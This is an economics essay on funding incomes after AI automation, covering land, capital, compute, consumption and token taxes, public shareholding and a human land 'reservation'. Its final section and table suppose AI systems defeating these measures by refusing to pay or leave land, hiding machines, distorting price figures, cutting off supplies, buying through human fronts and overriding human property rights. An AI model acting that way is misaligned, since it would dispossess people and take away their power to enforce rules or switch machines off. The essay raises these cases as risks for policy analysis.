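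Food could become expensive sooner than that, because fields near cities and power lines may earn more from solar panels than from crops before panels cover most of the Sahara.

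## Taxes, transfers and reserved resources

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so dividing it equally among about 8.3 billion people would give each person roughly $14,500 a year. The table shows the share of world output needed to pay everyone a smaller income, if the population stays the same.

| Yearly income for everyone | Today | After output grows tenfold | And food, housing and energy cost 5 times as much | Or 10 times as much |
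|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| $3,000 | 21% | 2.1% | 7% | 13% |
| $10,000 | 69% | 7% | 24% | 44% |

The last two columns assume that people spend 60% of this income on food, housing and energy, and that the income rises enough to buy the same goods as before. Korinek thinks "a small sliver" of the extra output from AGI could compensate workers for lost wages. The third column supports him, but the last two show how much his claim depends on scarce goods staying affordable. If everything people bought became ten times as expensive, tenfold growth would not make the income any easier to provide.

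These are gross costs. Many people would pay more in tax than they received, and payments limited to the poor would cost far less.

### Taxing land

Most taxes discourage people from supplying whatever is taxed, but a land tax does not reduce the amount of land. In the valley with 1,500 machines, a hectare rents for 20 sacks. If the government takes 10 of them, the owner still does best by renting to the highest bidder. The owner cannot pass the tax on, because tenants already pay all that the land is worth to them. The harvest stays at 4,000 sacks and the tax raises 1,000, which gives each of the 100 people four times what they need to survive.

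Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that such taxes could let everyone gain from AI. In the valley, the machines cut total wages from 500 sacks to 125 and raised land rents from 500 to 2,000. A 25% tax on the landowners' gain would replace all the lost wages and still leave landowners with more than three times their old income.

Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that the tax doesn't interfere with a free market. If people could have bought insurance against AI before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would now owe the losers money. Such insurance doesn't exist, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology not yet imagined, so the tax makes those payments instead.

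A permanent new land tax would still hurt some owners, because it lowers the price of a plot at once, even if the owner paid the full price last week. Governments also have to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests taxing other fixed inputs, such as radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites, but warns against taxing things that only look fixed. Known rare earth deposits are limited, for example, but a heavy tax would discourage companies from looking for more.

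Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income, so even a 100% tax on that income would fund only about $720 a year per person today. After tenfold growth it would fund $7,200, and more if the owners' share rose. Revenue would grow with the rents that make food and housing expensive, and this is a strong argument for relying on the tax if land becomes the main constraint.

### Taxing capital and compute

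Taxes on capital are riskier because people can respond by building less of it, as Albrecht argued. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need to invest at all, from any excess. Taxing the normal return reduces investment, but taxing only the excess does not.

One way to tax only the profit above a normal return is to let companies deduct investments immediately. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips and gets back $112 a year later. A 30% tax on the $12 profit reduces its return from 12% to 8.4%. If it can instead deduct the whole $100 at once, it saves $30 in tax and so invests only $70 of its own money. It later pays 30% of the $112 in tax and keeps $78.40, which is still a 12% return on its $70. The government in effect holds a 30% stake in the investment, and for this to work, it also has to share the losses when investments fail.

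Unlike a profit tax, a tax on each robot or chip applies however little the machine earns. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that this difference affects whether firms replace workers. If replacing a worker adds $10,000 to profit, the firm still gains $7,000 after a 30% profit tax, so it replaces the worker. A $12,000 tax on the robot would make the replacement unprofitable. This result takes the supply of capital as given, so it does not address Albrecht's worry that savers might stop paying for machines. Korinek and Lockwood regard robot and compute taxes as a second choice while people still do most of the consuming, because such taxes discourage useful investment.

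Capital can also leave the country. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore predicts that a universal income will need international coordination. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of the cost of employing a worker goes to the government in tax, so a job that costs the employer $60,000 raises about $20,000. If the company replaces the worker with a foreign AI service that charges $50,000, its profit at home rises by only $10,000, and a 25% tax on that raises $2,500. Much of the $50,000 may become profit in another country. Governments that compete for AI companies have a reason to keep their taxes low, but they don't have to worry that land will move abroad if they tax it.

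Policies proposed for the next few years can also tax workers who benefit from AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI replaces some workers while the engineers who build it earn more. To keep displaced workers' consumption at its old level, the tax rate on the engineers must rise at first, but it can fall later because they become so rich that a smaller percentage is enough. To keep displaced workers' share of output constant, the rate has to keep rising. When one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are at first too small to pay for the compensation. These results assume that AI still needs people to build it, so they apply to a transition, not to an economy with AGI.

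Some AI companies accept the principle. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's 2026 call for a tax system that depends more on capital, and a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the solution would involve "taxes on people like me". Neither statement commits the company to a tax rate.

### Taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that taxes on wages can raise as a share of output:

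maximum revenue = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

where ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 5% when the labour share is 5%. They therefore expect governments to turn to consumption taxes, which reach money from any source when people spend it.

A constant consumption tax, unlike a tax on returns, does not penalise saving. With a 25% tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. If its owner invests it at 10% for a year, it buys $88 worth, which is still 10% more. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that raising all American tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%, because revenue is a quarter of output and consumption is about two thirds. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to one third of output, the rate would have to be 75%.

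*Position* (2026) calls for research on taxing AI tokens. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only tokens that consumers buy, so that a bakery would not avoid useful AI bookkeeping to save tax. A percentage of the price would also work better than a fixed amount per token. A levy of $1 on $10 worth of tokens is a 10% tax. If the price fell 13-fold, as the cost of a given level of AI performance has each year, the same levy would be a 130% tax.

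None of these taxes would raise much from AI systems that own capital and sell almost nothing to people. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taking part of the AI systems' capital each year. Suppose the systems own 1,000 units, which grow by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax gives people 48 units in the first year, and the capital keeps growing. A 20% tax gives them 240 units in the first year but shrinks the capital, and from the tenth year onwards people receive less each year than they would have with the lower tax.

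In the simplest version, the best rate depends only on people's patience and is about 4%. With a more realistic assumption about how people value extra consumption, it is about 11%. Both rates assume that the AI systems pay.

### Public ownership

A government can also buy shares in AI companies or give them directly to citizens. Owning shares does not discourage investment, and the shares should gain value if wages and wage tax revenue collapse. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe them as a form of insurance.

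A fund that pays everyone an income from shares would be expensive to set up. If it pays out 4% of its value each year, an annual income of $3,000 requires $75,000 in shares per person, or more than five years of world output. If the shares were going to rise tenfold, buying $7,500 worth per person now would be enough. That would still cost about half a year's output, and share prices may already reflect some of the expected growth. A company could instead promise to share any exceptionally large profits, but such windfall clauses are voluntary.

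Publicly owned compute is a less dependable source of income. A chip that rents for $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year if it is never idle, but the owner has to pay for power and eventually replace it. Once chips are plentiful, competition will push rents down to roughly those costs. Public data centres could still guarantee people access to AI, or stop a few companies from overcharging them.

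### When cash is not enough

Suppose a government pays everyone $10,000 a year, and each person spends $6,000 of it on food, housing and energy. If those prices rise fivefold, the same necessities cost $30,000. People could no longer afford them even if everything else became free.

Adjusting the payment for average inflation might make matters worse. In this example, rich owners do most of the spending, and only 10% of their spending goes to food, housing and energy, so those goods make up about 10% of the national price index. If everything else becomes 80% cheaper, the index falls by about a third. A payment tied to it would fall by the same proportion while the recipients' cost of living tripled. The payment would need to be tied to an index based on what poor people buy.

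*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests tying the payment to total output or capital. A universal income worth a quarter of output could pay for the land needed to feed everyone a plant-only diet, however high rents rose. That diet would need about a quarter of today's farmland, which would cost a quarter of total farmland rents, and those rents can never exceed total output. The land would cost 1.25% of output if farmland earned 5% of the world's income, and 21% if it earned 84%, as landowners did in one of the earlier examples.

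Cash transfers can raise the price of scarce goods. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models this effect as depending on how people spend an extra dollar. If tenants spend 40 cents of it on land and landowners spend 10 cents, moving a dollar from landowners to tenants raises total rents by about 33 cents. Tenants still keep at least two thirds of the benefit.

The government could instead guarantee quantities, such as a certain amount of electricity or a home of a certain size. This moves the risk of higher prices from the recipient to the government, which can protect itself by owning land and power stations. But cash lets people buy the same things or choose something they prefer. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that giving goods directly is the cheapest way to ensure that everyone gets a minimum amount of a particular good, but otherwise has no general advantage.

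Another option is to give everyone points that they can spend only on a scarce good and cannot sell. With equal points, 100 people each get 1% of the available land, regardless of wealth. But someone who would prefer a smaller home and more money cannot make that trade.

### Land and energy that people may not sell

Korinek lists three long-run policies for an economy shared with AI systems: a subsistence income, a human "reservation", and steering technological progress. Under the reservation, as Korinek and Stiglitz explain it, the law would stop people from transferring to AI systems the share of land and other scarce inputs they start out owning, so they could keep using these resources however high prices rose. Energy has no permanent stock to set aside, so people would need a lasting right to use a certain amount each year. At today's average, that would be about 2.3 kilowatts per person.

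Without a ban, many people would sell their land to AI systems. These systems might be more patient than people and could earn more from the land, so they would offer prices that few owners would refuse. A family that sold its land and spent the money would leave itself and its children with nothing to fall back on when food became expensive.

The ban would also cost people income. The 1,500 square metres that can feed one person grow about $450 worth of food a year at the yields used earlier, but machines might pay $4,500 a year to rent the same land. A person who could not rent it out would then be about $4,050 a year worse off.

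Short leases would avoid most of this cost. People could collect the high rent while it was worth more than the food their fields could grow, and take the fields back if food became too expensive. Leases would have to end at different times so that enough land was always available for the next harvest. But short leases would work only if the machines left when the lease ended.

A permanent ban on sales also prevents owners from borrowing against the land or selling it to pay for medical treatment. If the ban covers sales to other people as well, owners cannot easily move to another city. A ban that covers only AI buyers is less restrictive, but AI systems could then buy land through people acting on their behalf.

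Reserving what people already own also does nothing for those who own no land, so a fair reservation would have to begin by redistributing land. But equal ownership can make land use less equal. Suppose one person has 70% of the income from other sources but 30% of the land, and another has the reverse. If people spend half their money on land, as in the earlier model, each uses half of it. Dividing ownership equally would let the first person use 60%. Governments therefore have to consider income and land ownership together.

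### Steering technology

Governments can try to raise wages before any redistribution by encouraging technology that makes workers more useful. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest ending tax deductions for interest, which make machines cheaper to finance, and taxing carbon so that inventors focus on saving resources instead of labour. Shorter patents would let consumers benefit from new technology sooner but could slow innovation.

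It is hard to predict which inventions will help workers. A coding assistant may make a programmer more productive this year and replace them next year. A country that holds back automation may also lose business to one that does not. Korinek and Lockwood add that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value.

Steering can still make what people need cheaper. Crops that yield twice as much or homes that need half the energy would let any basic income buy more. This seems the more durable aim because it remains useful after full automation.

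### Would people keep the power to claim a share?

All these policies depend on governments wanting to help people whose work they no longer need. One pessimistic argument is based on an analogy between AI and oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, while one funded by oil can ignore them. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, summarise two decades of research arguing that oil makes states more likely to be autocratic, badly run and prone to civil conflict. Revenue from AI could have the same effect. It could also be worse, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

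Oil states have differed widely, however, in how well their people have fared. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money widely when they fear being overthrown from below. Machines that could police a population might remove that fear, and with it a reason to share.

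Norway is a more hopeful example because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel 2026) cites Norway, Chile and Australia as evidence that oil and gas need not crowd out manufacturing. That evidence concerns a different part of the resource curse, so it is of little help in judging whether citizens keep their political power.

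Democracies already support many people who do not work. Pensioners receive a large part of public spending in rich countries, and they vote in large numbers. American voters showed in November 2026 that they could still restrict data centres. The optimistic case is stronger if help becomes cheap, because a few generous people in power could then provide it. But low cost does not guarantee support. Congress expanded payments to families with children in 2021, which sharply reduced child poverty, but then let the expansion lapse.

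Pensioners also live in countries that still depend on workers. If people lost their importance as workers, taxpayers and soldiers at the same time, they would have few other ways to defend their votes. Jan Kulveit replied to Trammell and Patel that people's ability to cause disruption would matter less as states came to rely on machines, and that point applies here too.

It is therefore safer to establish these claims while people's work still matters. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that income taxes, value-added taxes and the welfare state each followed a major economic change, sometimes late. A late response was tolerable when people could still strike or vote, but after full automation, those who had not secured a share might have nothing to bargain with.

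The measures differ in what governments would have to enforce if AI systems held real power:

| Measure | What governments must be able to do | How AI systems could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Land tax | Identify owners and take land from those who don't pay | Refuse to leave |
| Capital or compute tax | Count machines and seize some of them | Hide machines or move them abroad |
| Consumption tax | Record what people buy | Sell little or nothing to people |
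| Public shareholding | Force companies to pay dividends | Keep reinvesting the profits |
| Indexed income | Measure prices honestly and collect enough tax | Distort the figures or withhold revenue |
| Guaranteed quantities | Control enough land, homes and power plants | Cut off supplies |
| Human reservation | Detect disguised buyers and defend the boundaries | Buy through human fronts or take the land |
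| Steering technology | Inspect what developers build | Continue the work in secret or elsewhere |

Land is the easiest of these to find and tax, but a land tax is of little use if nobody can evict an AI system that refuses to pay. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposals assume AI systems do not use their power to cancel human property rights. They note that the people who set property rules in the past were not always the most intelligent, and that people might still be able to threaten to switch machines off. They think that if the gap in intelligence became too large, people could no more enforce their rights than a two-year-old could against adults.
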